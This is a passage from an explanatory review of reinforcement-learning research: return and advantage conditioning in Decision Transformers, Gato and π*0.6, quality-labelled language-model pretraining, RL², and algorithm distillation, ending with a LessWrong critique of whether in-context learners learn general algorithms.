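|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 290.6 | 185.6 | 62.0 | 32.6 |
| Qbert | 13,734 | 11,277 | 11,700 | 4,227 |
| Seaquest | 5,174 | 1,176 | 643 | 1,415 |
| Bank Heist | 5 | 63 | 20 | 1,070 |
| Video Pinball | 1,008 | 1,141 | 0 | 85,351 |

The model beat behaviour cloning in 31 of the 41 games. Agents trained on a single game still did best overall.

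The transformer's scores rose with model size. A model with 40 million parameters averaged 95% of human level over five training runs, while the largest model reached 126% in a single run. CQL did not improve with size, and its larger networks did much worse when adapted to new games. CQL used a convolutional network, so the architecture could explain part of the difference. When Lee and colleagues trained that network to predict actions from returns, it beat CQL at every size but did worse than the transformer, which suggests that both the training method and the architecture matter.

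Lee and colleagues also tested filtering, using the 40-million-parameter models. Keeping only the top 10% of episodes improved behaviour cloning, but the Decision Transformer trained on all the episodes still did better. If the best episodes were of average length, the filter would leave about 10 million steps per game, so a shortage of data is a less convincing explanation for the gap than it was in the earlier Atari experiments. This result is the best evidence that return conditioning can beat filtered behaviour cloning on image tasks.

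To test adaptation, they held back five games, including Pong and Space Invaders, and fine-tuned the trained model separately on each, which meant continuing to train its weights on 1% of that game's log. The model did better than four other pretrained networks and CQL trained from scratch. The comparison did not include a Decision Transformer trained from scratch on the same 1%, so it doesn't show how much the other 41 games helped.

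### Gato: 604 tasks and no target return

DeepMind's agent Gato learned from a much wider range of data. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained one transformer with 1.2 billion parameters on 604 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, a real robot arm that stacks blocks, image captioning and conversation.

They turned all of this into one stream of tokens:

- **Text** becomes pieces of words, numbered from 0 to 31,999.
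- **Images** are cut into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, and a small network turns each patch into a vector.
- **Button presses** and other discrete values become whole numbers from 0 to 1,023.
- **Continuous values**, such as joint positions and motor commands, are scaled to lie between −1 and 1 and sorted into 1,024 equal bins, numbered from 32,000 to 33,023.

For example, a scaled motor command of 0.5 falls into bin 768, so its token is 32,768. To control a robot, the model outputs one such token for each number in the action, and the program converts the tokens back into motor commands. Training computes the loss only on text and actions, so Gato never learns to predict images or a robot's sensor readings.

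Gato's training also leaves out the target return. For each control task, Reed and colleagues found the highest average return the expert agent had sustained over a run of episodes, and kept only episodes that reached at least 80% of it. This is filtered behaviour cloning on a very large scale. Reed and colleagues say they chose purely supervised training for simplicity, and that Gato could in principle also be trained with reinforcement learning.

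Gato does not need a target return as input, but it may need some indication of the task, because different tasks can look alike and use the same controls. In training, a quarter of the sequences therefore began with a prompt taken from another episode of the same task. When Reed and colleagues tested Gato on the control tasks, they used part of a successful demonstration as the prompt.

Gato scored more than halfway between random play and the expert's score on over 450 of the 604 tasks. It stacked unfamiliar block shapes about as reliably as an agent trained only for stacking. Its conversation was often superficial or wrong. Larger versions performed better with the same amount of training data, as in the Atari work.

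Sharing one network across tasks made Gato worse at Atari. It matched or beat the average human in 23 games, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari beat the average human in 44. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) concludes that Gato did not yet fully benefit from sharing one model across tasks. Reed and colleagues expect a larger network to do better, but they kept Gato small enough to control a robot in real time.

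They also fine-tuned a smaller version on four tasks it had never seen and compared it with a network trained from scratch. Pretraining helped with balancing a pole and an assembly task. In the Atari game Boxing, the network trained from scratch did better than every pretrained version, which makes the missing comparison in Lee and colleagues' experiment more important. The clearest success came from the real robot, which had always stacked red blocks on blue ones. After fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations, the full-sized Gato stacked blue on green 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a network trained from scratch.

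### Adapting from a short demonstration

Reed and colleagues would have preferred to teach Gato new tasks through the prompt alone, but demonstrations were too long to fit in its 1,024-token context. Prompting Decision Transformer (2022) learns new tasks from prompts on a smaller scale, within families of similar tasks such as a simulated robot running in different directions.

Each training sequence begins with a few steps from a demonstration of the same task, written as returns-to-go, states and actions, followed by the usual recent history. For a new task from the same family, the user supplies a few demonstration steps and leaves the weights fixed. The model infers the task in context from these steps, but does not explore on its own.

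### Quality labels for text

Return conditioning also has a counterpart in language models, with a score for the text in place of the return. Quark (2022) uses it to fine-tune a model in rounds. The model writes samples, a scoring program rates them, and each sample gets a token for its score band. The model then trains to predict each text from its token, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. In the next round, it writes new samples conditioned on the token for the highest band. Upside-down reinforcement learning uses much the same loop of acting, labelling and retraining.

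*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) applied labels from the start of training. A reward model, a network that scores text according to human preferences, rates each passage. The passage then gets a "good" or "bad" token in front of it, and the language model trains on the result in the ordinary way. When someone uses the model, the program puts the "good" token in front of the output. The model can still learn vocabulary and facts from an abusive passage, while learning that such a passage follows the "bad" token.

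This method reduced undesirable text by up to a factor of ten, even in response to prompts designed to provoke it, and the model kept its performance on other tasks. It also worked much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on feedback. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), which covers the same experiments, reports that the method outperformed the other four tested, except that discarding low-scoring data gave better results on programming problems and another method better resisted attempts to provoke toxic text.

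Return conditioning suits text well. If the score depends only on the words, luck can't affect it, so the model won't mistake a lucky outcome for a good choice, as it can with gambles. Good text still has to be common enough in the training data, and the model will also learn any mistakes in the scoring.

Google labelled part of the pretraining data for its PaLM 2 model (2023) in a similar way and, according to *Aligning language models with human preferences*, got good results on toxicity. But developers generally pretrain on text without quality labels and then use reinforcement learning to raise the scores directly.

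### From language models to robot policies

Training from scratch takes a great deal of computation, as *Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025) explains, so robotics researchers increasingly built on models already trained on text and images. In 2023, Google trained a model of this kind, called RT-2, to output robot actions directly. Such systems are known as vision-language-action models. In *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, Timothy B. Lee (2026) compares RT-2's importance for robotics with that of GPT-3 for language models.

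Most of these models learned by copying demonstrations, so they had the usual weakness of behaviour cloning, which is difficulty recovering from their own mistakes. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes an agent for robots, games and computer interfaces, and reports that supervised training alone rarely made it robust to its own mistakes. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, says it is easy to get a robot to succeed half the time using demonstrations, but very hard to make it succeed every time.

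### π\*0.6: asking for a better-than-expected action

In 2025, the company brought back a form of return conditioning to deal with this problem. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, start with a model pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of robot demonstrations. They then improve it on a particular task in rounds:

1. The robot attempts the task many times. People label each attempt a success or a failure, and sometimes take over to correct a mistake.
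2. A second network, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain until success. Failed attempts count as very long ones.
3. A program uses these predictions to label each recorded action as better or worse than a threshold.
4. The robot's model trains on all the data, with the label as an extra text input that reads "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". Human corrections always count as positive.

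When the robot works, the program always supplies the positive label.

The advantage compares what happened over the next N steps with what the value function expected. Each step has a reward of −1, so the value V is minus the expected number of steps left:

advantage = rewards over N steps + V(after N steps) − V(now)

Suppose the value function predicts that a robot folding a shirt needs another 300 steps. After 50 steps, it predicts that 220 remain. The advantage is −50 − 220 + 300 = 30, because the robot is 30 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the second prediction had been 280, the advantage would have been −30.

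As in return conditioning, the model learns from bad attempts as well as good ones, its training is supervised, and the user asks for good behaviour through an input. Bayes' rule again gives the policy it learns, with the positive label in place of the requested return. Kumar, Peng and Levine found in 2019 that conditioning on the advantage worked better than conditioning on the return.

The value function allows parts of an episode to be judged separately. If a robot folds both sleeves well and then drops the shirt, a return label marks the whole attempt as a failure, while the advantage can still be positive for the sleeves. The request is also relative to the current situation. When a shirt is badly tangled, the recorded data may have no example of finishing quickly from there, but it probably has examples of doing better than average.

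The three-state stitching problem shows how this can help. Suppose equal numbers of episodes start in A and B. Half of those from A reach C and then fail, while all of those from B reach C and succeed, so two-thirds of the visits to C succeed and C has a value of 2/3. Every episode from A has a return of 0, so A has a value of 0. With N = 1, the step from A to C has an advantage of 0 + 2/3 − 0 = 2/3. At C, the good action has an advantage of 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 and the bad one has −2/3. The better action now gets a positive label at both states, even though no recorded episode from A succeeded.

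This benefit shrinks as N grows, because the label then depends more on how the rest of that episode turned out. Luck within those N steps still affects the label, but the value function averages out later luck. The value function learns directly from the recorded outcomes, without temporal-difference learning, so it estimates how well past behaviour did from each state, not how well the best policy could do. Amin and colleagues accept this limitation because they found the simpler method very reliable.

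They tested the method on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. The final version completed more than twice as many espresso and varied laundry tasks per hour as the model fine-tuned on demonstrations, and failed about half as often. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except varied laundry. Two rounds of 300 attempts, with no human corrections, raised the number of T-shirts and shorts folded per hour by 50%. Box assembly slowed at first, then doubled in speed after the second round.

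Amin and colleagues also used the T-shirts and shorts task to compare their method with two others that used the same robot data. One gives more weight to actions with a high advantage, which is close to filtered behaviour cloning, and the other is PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Both completed far fewer tasks per hour than theirs. The comparison favours conditioning over filtering, but it covers a single task, and the filtering method started from a model that had been pretrained without advantage labels. PPO is also designed to learn from fresh data rather than old recordings. None of the comparisons used the plain return as the label, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from the value function.

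A successor, π0.7, followed in April 2026. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that π0.7's training data are labelled for quality and speed, so that poor recordings remain useful. According to Physical Intelligence's own results in *π0.7* (2026), this one general model performs as well as models fine-tuned for single tasks, and it let a new type of robot fold laundry without any laundry data from that robot.

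### Many policies, but no trial and error in the context

π\*0.6 does improve by trial and error, but only by changing its weights. After each round of attempts, Amin and colleagues retrain it from the pretrained model on all the data collected for the task. Customers adapt the company's newest models in the same general way: Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service where they upload data and fine-tune a model.

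The Multi-Game Decision Transformer and Gato can switch between many policies according to their context. Neither learned to use its own failures to do better in the next episode, and they had little chance to learn this from their training data. Gato's Atari episodes average about 20,000 tokens, and its context holds roughly a twentieth of an episode. Lee and colleagues trained the Multi-Game Decision Transformer on DQN logs that record agents improving over millions of steps, but its context holds only four steps. For Gato, Reed and colleagues also recorded expert agents while those agents were training, but discarded most of the evidence of learning when they removed the low-scoring episodes.

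## 2016–2022: learning inside the context, and algorithm distillation

In 2016, two groups trained recurrent networks to learn by trial and error in their context, by having them practise on many tasks. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer and Gato did not learn by trial and error in context, but algorithm distillation achieved something similar to the 2016 work in 2022, using only recorded data. It trained a transformer to predict the actions of agents that were still learning.

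### RL²: a memory that lasts across episodes

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. The hidden state serves as a memory that changes with every input, even when the weights stay fixed.

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) trained such a network as an agent over a series of trials. Each trial starts with a randomly chosen task and a cleared hidden state. The agent then plays several episodes of that task. The environment resets after each episode, but the hidden state carries over. At every step, the network receives the current state, its last action, the resulting reward and a flag marking the end of an episode.

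A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the total reward over the whole trial, which gives the agent a reason to explore. On the grid with a hidden goal, an agent that searches thoroughly in the first episode can collect the reward quickly in the later ones. The review *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two speeds of learning. The weights change slowly, over many trials, while the hidden state adapts to a new task within a few episodes.

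Duan and colleagues first tested the method on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between several slot-machine arms. Each arm pays 1 with its own unknown probability and otherwise nothing, so the agent has to balance trying new arms against using the best one found so far. They compared RL² with several methods that people had designed for this problem:

- **UCB** adds a bonus to each arm's average reward and picks the highest total. The bonus is c × √(2 log t / n), where t is the number of pulls so far, n is the number of pulls of that arm and c is a constant. With c = 1 and t = 100, an arm with an average of 0.7 after 90 pulls gets a total of 1.02, while an arm with an average of 0.5 after 10 pulls gets 1.46. UCB therefore tries the second arm again.
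- **Thompson sampling** draws one possible set of payout probabilities, in proportion to how likely each set is given the results so far, and picks the best arm for that set. This is a form of posterior sampling.
- **The Gittins index** gives each arm a score that leads to optimal choices when play goes on for ever and future rewards are discounted. Duan and colleagues used approximations of it.

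The table gives the average total reward over 1,000 bandit problems.

| Arms | Pulls | Random choice | Thompson sampling | UCB | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 5 | 500 | 249.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² does about as well as the best methods on short bandit problems but does worse than they do with 50 arms and 500 pulls. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same network by supervised learning to imitate records of the Gittins method, and it matched that method on new problems. The network could therefore carry out a better learning procedure than the one reinforcement learning had found. Algorithm distillation later applied the same idea of imitating a learner to more complex tasks.

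The pattern was similar on random decision processes with 10 states and 5 actions. With 10 episodes per task, RL² earned 156.2 and the best of the designed methods earned 150.2. With 100 episodes, RL² earned 1,913.7 and the best of the designed methods earned 1,973.9.

In a third test, the agent saw images from inside a small maze and had to reach the same target in each of two episodes. Its successful searches took 52.4 steps on average in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. When Duan and colleagues added three episodes beyond the two used in training, the average in those episodes was between 42 and 44 steps, so the agent kept most of its gain but didn't improve further. Sometimes it lost track of the target and searched again. These figures come from the best training run, and results varied greatly between runs.

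### Learning procedures that fit their tasks

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) independently developed nearly the same method in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. They trace the idea to Hochreiter and colleagues (2001), whose recurrent network learned new supervised problems from a familiar family with its weights fixed. Wang and colleagues also froze the weights before testing. When they removed the reward from the network's input, its performance on bandit problems fell to chance, which confirms that it was learning from its rewards.

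One experiment tested whether the agent would give up reward to gain information. It had 11 arms and five pulls. One of the first ten arms gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1, and the position of the best arm changed from task to task. The eleventh arm gave between 0.1 and 1, and the amount indicated which arm gave 5. A random choice among the first ten yields 1.4 on average, while the eleventh yields only 0.55. But an agent that starts with the eleventh arm can then collect 5 four times, for an average total of 20.55. An agent that instead searches for the best arm by trying the others one by one averages about 11. The trained network learned to pull the eleventh arm first and then use the information.

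UCB and Thompson sampling did worse in this experiment because they treat each arm separately, whereas the network had learned from its training tasks how the arms were related. Wang and colleagues also trained networks on pairs of arms whose payout probabilities always added up to 1, so each result gave information about both arms. This specialisation made the networks worse on pairs with unrelated probabilities than networks trained on unrelated pairs.

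Both 2016 methods require the network to act in the environment throughout training, which can take a great deal of experience. When DeepMind researchers later compared RL² with algorithm distillation, they trained RL² for a billion steps.

### How algorithm distillation works

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, wanted a model that could learn by trial and error but whose own training used only records. They define an algorithm very broadly, as a policy that takes a long history as its input:

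P(aₜ | o₀, a₀, r₀, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Here o is an observation, a is an action and r is a reward. "Long" means long enough to include some learning, which usually takes several episodes.

An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent fits this definition, although its history acts indirectly. Past rewards change its weights, and the weights determine its next action. The result is still a rule that turns histories into actions, so a second network can learn to imitate it without ever seeing the first network's weights. The method has three stages:

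1. A program picks a task and trains a new agent on it from scratch, using an existing reinforcement-learning algorithm (the source algorithm). It saves every observation, action and reward in order, from the first clumsy episodes to the last skilled ones. It repeats this for many tasks.
2. A transformer trains on stretches of these learning histories. Each stretch usually covers several episodes, and the transformer learns to predict every action from what came before it.
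3. To test the transformer, the program gives it a new task and an empty context. The transformer acts, and the program adds each observation, action and reward to the context. Once the context is full, the oldest steps drop out. The weights never change.

The training loss is the next-token loss on actions, summed over all the histories n and time steps t:

L(θ) = − Σₙ Σₜ log P_θ(aₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ | hₜ₋₁⁽ⁿ⁾, oₜ⁽ⁿ⁾)

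Here h is the history up to the previous step, and θ the transformer's weights. In practice, the transformer reads only as much of h as fits in its context.

Algorithm distillation is behaviour cloning with a long context. The model's input includes past rewards but no returns-to-go, and the user sets no target return. Laskin and colleagues argue that a target return could not replace exploration in their tasks, because an agent can't act on a request for a high return until it knows where the goal is.

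The transformer was tiny by the standards of language models, with four layers and vectors of 64 numbers. In most experiments, the program hid 30% of the input tokens at random during training to make the model less likely to memorise the data.

### Why imitating a learner can produce improvement

The model is trained only to predict recorded actions, including the bad ones, but it can lower its loss by predicting improvement in the agent's actions.

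Suppose a recorded agent chose the best move 30% of the time in one episode and 40% in the next, and two models predict whether it will make the best move in the second episode. The first predicts no change in behaviour and gives the best move a probability of 0.3. The second predicts some improvement and gives it 0.4. The average loss is 0.70 for the first model and 0.67 for the second, so training slightly favours the second.

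If the agent had jumped from 30% to 70%, the loss would be 0.95 for a model that predicted no change and 0.61 for one that predicted the improvement. Training therefore favours predicting improvement more strongly when the recorded agents learn quickly.

At test time, the improvement can build on itself. Given its own poor first episodes as context, the model predicts what a learning agent would do next, which is to act a little better. The program carries out those actions and adds them to the context, so the model's next predictions start from slightly better behaviour and improve on it again. The process levels off when the context resembles the end of a training history, where the recorded agents had stopped improving.

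To predict a better action, the model also has to work out which action is better on this task. Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, use Bayes' rule to describe what a perfectly trained model would do. If x is the context and M is a possible task, then:

P(a | x) = Σ P(M | x) × P(a | x, M)

The sum is over all tasks. The first factor is the probability of the task given the context. The second is how often the source algorithm takes action a on that task after producing such a context. Suppose the context makes it 75% likely that the goal is on the right and 25% likely that it is on the left. At this stage of learning, source agents move right 80% of the time if the goal is on the right, and 10% of the time if it is on the left. The model then moves right with probability 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.625.

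Ma and colleagues call this posterior sampling. Unlike Thompson sampling, the usual kind, which acts optimally for the task it draws, this model acts as the source algorithm would, including making its mistakes.

The formula is also less informative than it seems when the context contains the complete history. Ma and colleagues define the source algorithm as a rule that chooses its actions from the history alone, so the second factor would then be the same for every task, and identifying the task would add nothing. In practice, the context holds only the latest few episodes of a long training run, and identifying the task helps to make up for the missing record of what the agent learned earlier.

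### Three episodes in the Dark Room

The main test environment, the Dark Room, is the earlier 9×9 grid with a hidden goal, under slightly different rules. The goal can also be the centre cell, which makes 81 tasks, and the agent can stay where it is. Every episode lasts exactly 20 steps, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step on the goal, so it should get there quickly and stay. *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation* (Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) gives the rules in detail.

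If the columns and rows are numbered from 1 to 9, the agent starts at (5, 5). In this example the goal is at (8, 3), so the shortest route takes five moves. The table shows how a successful run might go for a model whose context holds 60 steps.

| Episode | Context at the start | Behaviour | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty | Wanders towards the upper left and misses the goal | 0 |
| 2 | 20 steps without reward | Tries the other side, reaches the goal at step 11, leaves it, then returns at step 15 and stays | 7 |
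| 3 | 40 steps, including 7 rewards at (8, 3) | Walks straight to the goal and stays from step 5 | 16 |

With an empty context, the model has no evidence about the goal. Source agents move almost at random early in training, so wandering is the natural prediction. After the first episode, the context contains 20 unrewarded steps, so the cells visited can't be the goal. In the training histories, agents often tried other places after such a start. After the second episode, all the rewards in the context come from the same cell. Only the context changes across the three episodes, while the weights stay the same.

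By the start of the sixth episode, the first discovery of the goal has dropped out of the context. This does no harm, because the later successful episodes contain the same information.

This example compresses the process. Laskin and colleagues allowed 1,000 episodes for each test in the Dark Room and its variants.

### A bandit with the good arms reversed

Laskin and colleagues began with a 10-armed bandit lasting 100 pulls. In training, the reward was more likely to be under an odd-numbered arm 95% of the time. One version of the test reversed this, favouring even-numbered arms 95% of the time. The source algorithm was UCB. They compared algorithm distillation with RL² and with expert distillation, which trains the same way but only on expert trajectories.

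Algorithm distillation and RL² both learned reliably on problems like those in training. Expert distillation did better than random choice but much worse than either. When the even-numbered arms became the better ones, algorithm distillation still did nearly as well as UCB, while RL² and expert distillation did not adapt successfully.

The training objectives probably explain the difference. RL² learns whatever raises its reward, and preferring odd arms raised its reward in training. This fits what Wang and colleagues found with related arms. UCB has no such preference, because it initially treats all arms alike. The model that imitates UCB is therefore trained on histories in which the learner also tries even arms and stays with one if it gives high rewards. Imitating a general-purpose learner seems to have protected the model from some of the bias in its training tasks. But the change in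 tasks was mild, since the number of arms, the number of pulls and the kind of reward stayed the same.

### Hidden goals, keys and a water maze

The remaining experiments used four environments:

- **Dark Room** is the 9×9 task described above.
- **Dark Room (Hard)** has 17×17 cells and gives a single reward of 1, the first time the agent reaches the goal in an episode.
- **Dark Key-to-Door** hides both a key and a door in a 9×9 room. The agent gets 1 for finding the key and another 1 for then reaching the door. Episodes last 50 steps and start from a random cell.
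- **Watermaze** is a three-dimensional version of a classic animal experiment. The agent sees colour images of 72 × 96 pixels and has to find a hidden platform, using the patterns on the walls to get its bearings. The platform can be anywhere, so the number of tasks is unlimited. Episodes last 50 steps.

For the Dark environments, Laskin and colleagues collected 2,000 learning histories from A3C, an algorithm in which many copies of an agent act in parallel and train one shared network. For Watermaze, they collected 4,000 from a parallel version of DQN. They trained each transformer five times and tested every trained model on 20 tasks.

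Returns rose from episode to episode in all four environments while the weights stayed fixed. In the Dark environments, the final returns matched those of RL² after its billion steps of training, and in Watermaze they came within 13%. Laskin and colleagues treat RL² as a rough upper limit because, unlike algorithm distillation, it can practise in the environment during training.

The result in Dark Room (Hard) is the best evidence that the model explores, since nearly all the rewards in its context are 0 until it finds the goal. Dark Key-to-Door is the main test of generalisation. The key and the door can each be in 81 places, which makes 6,561 tasks, and fewer than 2,000 of them appeared in training. The model came close to the best possible return on tasks that were mostly new.

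These tasks were new only as combinations of key and door positions. Across 2,000 random training tasks, each cell contains the key about 25 times and the door about 25 times, so the model has almost certainly encountered every key position and every door position. The room, the controls and the order of the two goals never change. A simple rule such as "go back to where the reward was" might therefore explain much of the model's success, so it is disputed how much the results reveal about what it has learned.

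Later researchers used the same environments but often changed the rules, which makes scores from different papers hard to compare. In Dark Key-to-Door, Zisman and colleagues shortened the episodes to 40 steps, while *Filtering Learning Histories Enhances In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) started the agent in the middle of the room instead of in a random cell.

### Why expert distillation fails

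Expert distillation used the same transformer and long contexts as algorithm distillation and differed only in its data, which came from agents that had already mastered their tasks. Gato was trained similarly, but with shorter contexts and without the rewards.

In both versions of the Dark Room and in Watermaze, the returns of expert distillation stayed flat or fell over the episodes. Laskin and colleagues explain that the model's training data contained no exploration. An expert goes straight to the goal, but an agent on a new task has to search for it first.

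*Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, adds a second reason. Every expert episode ends in success, so the data contain no example of what to do after a failure. If the model moves to the wrong cell and gets no reward, its context is unlike any in its training data. The post suggests that the model probably picks one familiar goal position and keeps returning to it.

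Dark Key-to-Door was a partial exception, where performance improved slightly over time. Its episodes start from a random cell, so the agent sometimes begins next to the key and finds it without searching.

Long contexts are therefore not enough to produce learning by trial and error, because the training data must also show agents that fail and then do better. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of later work, calls the distribution of histories "the critical design variable".

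### Starting from a partly trained policy

The context can also start with another agent's experience. Laskin and colleagues took sections from different stages of learning histories on Dark Room test tasks, with behaviour ranging from nearly random to nearly expert. They put each section into the context of both models and let them continue.

Expert distillation improved slightly at first and then stayed at roughly the skill level it had been shown. Algorithm distillation kept improving until its policy was optimal or nearly optimal, and got there sooner when the starting policy was better.

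The comparison separates two abilities that the empty-context tests combine. Given useful evidence about the task, expert distillation can learn from its context and maintain the behaviour shown there, but only algorithm distillation does substantially better than its examples. A user with a few mediocre demonstrations could give them to algorithm distillation to shorten the search, which is hard to do with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm.

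### How many episodes the context must hold

Laskin and colleagues trained versions of the model with different context lengths. The first signs of learning appeared when the context was about as long as one episode. The model needed a context of two to four episodes to learn a nearly optimal policy.

A context one episode long can carry some information from one episode to the next, because at the first step of a new episode it still contains nearly all of the previous one, including any reward. But each new step pushes out an old one. By the middle of the new episode, half of the previous one is gone, and the reward may have dropped out of the context before the model reaches the goal again.

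The paper's text places this experiment in the Dark Room, where two to four episodes last 40 to 80 steps, but the figure caption places it in Dark Key-to-Door, where they last 100 to 200. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained its own version of algorithm distillation on a Dark Room task with contexts of 10, 50 and 100 steps, and the longest worked best.

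The method needs several episodes, which limits where it can be used. Laskin and colleagues therefore chose environments with short episodes. An Atari game can last thousands of steps, so even one episode would have been too long for the transformers they used.

A transformer isn't essential, however. Laskin and colleagues trained an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, on the same histories, and it also learned in context, but it did consistently worse. Making the transformer deeper or wider improved its results in Dark Key-to-Door, though even the smallest one showed some learning.

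### How many training tasks it takes

In another experiment, Laskin and colleagues varied the number of Dark Key-to-Door tasks in the training data and tested each model on the same new tasks for 300 episodes.

| Training tasks | Result on new tasks |
|---|---|
| 1, 9 or 18 | No learning in context |
| 37, 75 or 151 | Some learning, but poor performance overall |
| 1,212 or 2,424 | Best performance |

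A model trained on very few tasks can store their solutions in its weights, but those solutions don't help on a new task. As the number of tasks grows, memorising them becomes harder, and using the context becomes a better way to predict the recorded actions.

How much of the room the training tasks cover may also matter. Eighteen tasks can include at most 18 of the 81 key positions, so most test tasks would have the key in a cell where the model had never seen it. With 1,212 tasks, the key is in each cell about 15 times. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

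The larger numbers of tasks, 1,212 and 2,424, are also sizeable shares of the total (18% and 37%). Each task requires training a separate agent from scratch.

### Is it more data-efficient than its source?

Laskin and colleagues claim that algorithm distillation learns a more data-efficient algorithm than the one it imitates. On a new task, the transformer did reach a high return in far fewer steps than the source algorithm. This is surprising at first, because a faithful imitation of a slow learner should also be slow. A reader of the LessWrong post asked why the model didn't reproduce the source algorithm's poor performance.

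The transformer can learn in fewer episodes than A3C mostly because of how Laskin and colleagues recorded the data. A3C ran 100 copies of the agent in parallel, and the program saved each copy's history separately. If the shared network needs 20,000 episodes to master a task, each copy plays only 200 of them. Its record shows an agent going from random behaviour to mastery in 200 episodes, because it leaves out the other 99 copies, whose experience also trained the network. A transformer trained to imitate this record is therefore trained to master the task in 200 episodes too.

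To check that the gain didn't depend on parallel copies, Laskin and colleagues also ran A3C with a single copy on 2,048 Dark Key-to-Door tasks, for 2,000 episodes each. They kept every tenth episode, or 200 per task, so the agent appears to learn ten times as fast in the shortened histories. The transformer trained on these histories learned much faster than the source algorithm.

In both cases, the faster pace was already present in the training records. Son, Lee and Kim (2025) make the related point in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* that models of this kind inherit the faults of the algorithms they imitate, mainly because those algorithms update their policies gradually. Removing nine out of ten episodes from the records makes the updates look less gradual.

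The gain on a new task is still real, because the transformer learns from only its own 200 episodes, without the experience that the records left out. It can do so because its weights already contain knowledge that each source agent had to learn from scratch, such as the layout of the room and the fact that the goals stay in place. One success can be enough for it to locate a goal, whereas A3C needs many small updates before it goes there reliably.

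The comparison also leaves out the experience used to generate the training data. In the experiment with a single copy, the source agents played about 4.1 million episodes (2,048 × 2,000). An algorithm that learns one task from scratch needs none of this data. Algorithm distillation therefore saves experience overall only if the user has many similar tasks to solve, or already has the learning histories.

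Given enough time, the source algorithm also reaches a slightly higher return. It trains a separate network for each task, while the transformer handles all of them with one set of weights.

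## 2022–2024: has the transformer learned an algorithm, or only to recognise the task?

The improvement that algorithm distillation shows on new tasks has at least three possible explanations:

- **Task recognition.** The model works out which familiar task it faces and does what worked on that task in training.
- **Imitated improvement.** The model has learned how agents usually change during training. It estimates from the context how far the agent has got, and acts slightly better.
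- **A general rule.** The model has learned a procedure for turning rewards into better actions, and the procedure also works on tasks unlike those in training.

All three predict rising returns on tasks like those in training, but their predictions differ when conditions differ from training. For example, a tester could fill the context with a misleading history, such as a record from a different task, or make the goal cell subtract a point instead of adding one.

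| Explanation | Unfamiliar task | Misleading history | Changed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task recognition | Acts as on the most similar training task, then stops improving | Acts skilfully for the wrong task until new rewards contradict the history | Keeps doing what earned rewards in training |
| Imitated improvement | Looks more practised over time, whether or not returns rise | Acts like a beginner after a clumsy history, even one that reveals the goal | Follows the usual course of learning, even if it no longer pays |
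| General rule | Returns rise | Corrects itself as new rewards arrive | Switches to whatever now earns the most |

A model can also combine these abilities, for example by recognising the task and then matching its skill to the stage of learning shown in its context.

### What the 2022 experiments can tell apart

Most of the experiments by Laskin and colleagues fit all three explanations. In Dark Key-to-Door, a model could succeed by recognising where the key is and then where the door is. Success on the bandit with the good arms reversed shows that the model had not simply learned to prefer odd-numbered arms. But if 5% of the training problems favoured even arms, problems like the test ones did appear in training, though rarely, and a model could still recognise them with a little more evidence.

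The experiment that started the model on another agent's history is more informative. If a half-trained agent's history contains several visits to the goal, a model that only recognises tasks should go straight there. Algorithm distillation instead improved over further episodes, and took longer when the starting policy was worse. This fits imitated improvement better than task recognition, although a nearly random history may contain no reward, in which case any model would have to search.

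None of these experiments directly tests for a general rule. Laskin and colleagues trained a separate transformer for each environment, so no model had to use the same rule in more than one. They also didn't test a model on a task where the behaviour rewarded in training now reduced the reward.

### The critique on LessWrong

In *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper*, Sam Marks writes that the results first looked to him like evidence of a mesa-optimiser, a trained model that itself searches for outputs that score well on an internal objective. He changed his mind after examining the tasks. Dark Room tasks differ only in where the goal is, which he considers a "pathologically narrow" way of counting tasks. One rewarded episode is enough to show the goal's position.

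Marks suggests that the model follows a simple rule: if an episode in the context ended in reward, go to where it ended, and otherwise move more or less at random. He allows for a few refinements, such as trying a different part of the room after a failure, or acting less competently when the history looks incompetent. A model with this rule wouldn't need to plan or have a general way to balance exploring against using what it knows. The rule would also be useless on other kinds of task.

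He also says that if a model trained only on Dark Room tasks could learn in context to collect keys and unlock boxes, he would take that as strong evidence of a fairly general learning algorithm. Laskin and colleagues trained on key-and-door tasks before testing on them, so their experiments don't meet this standard.

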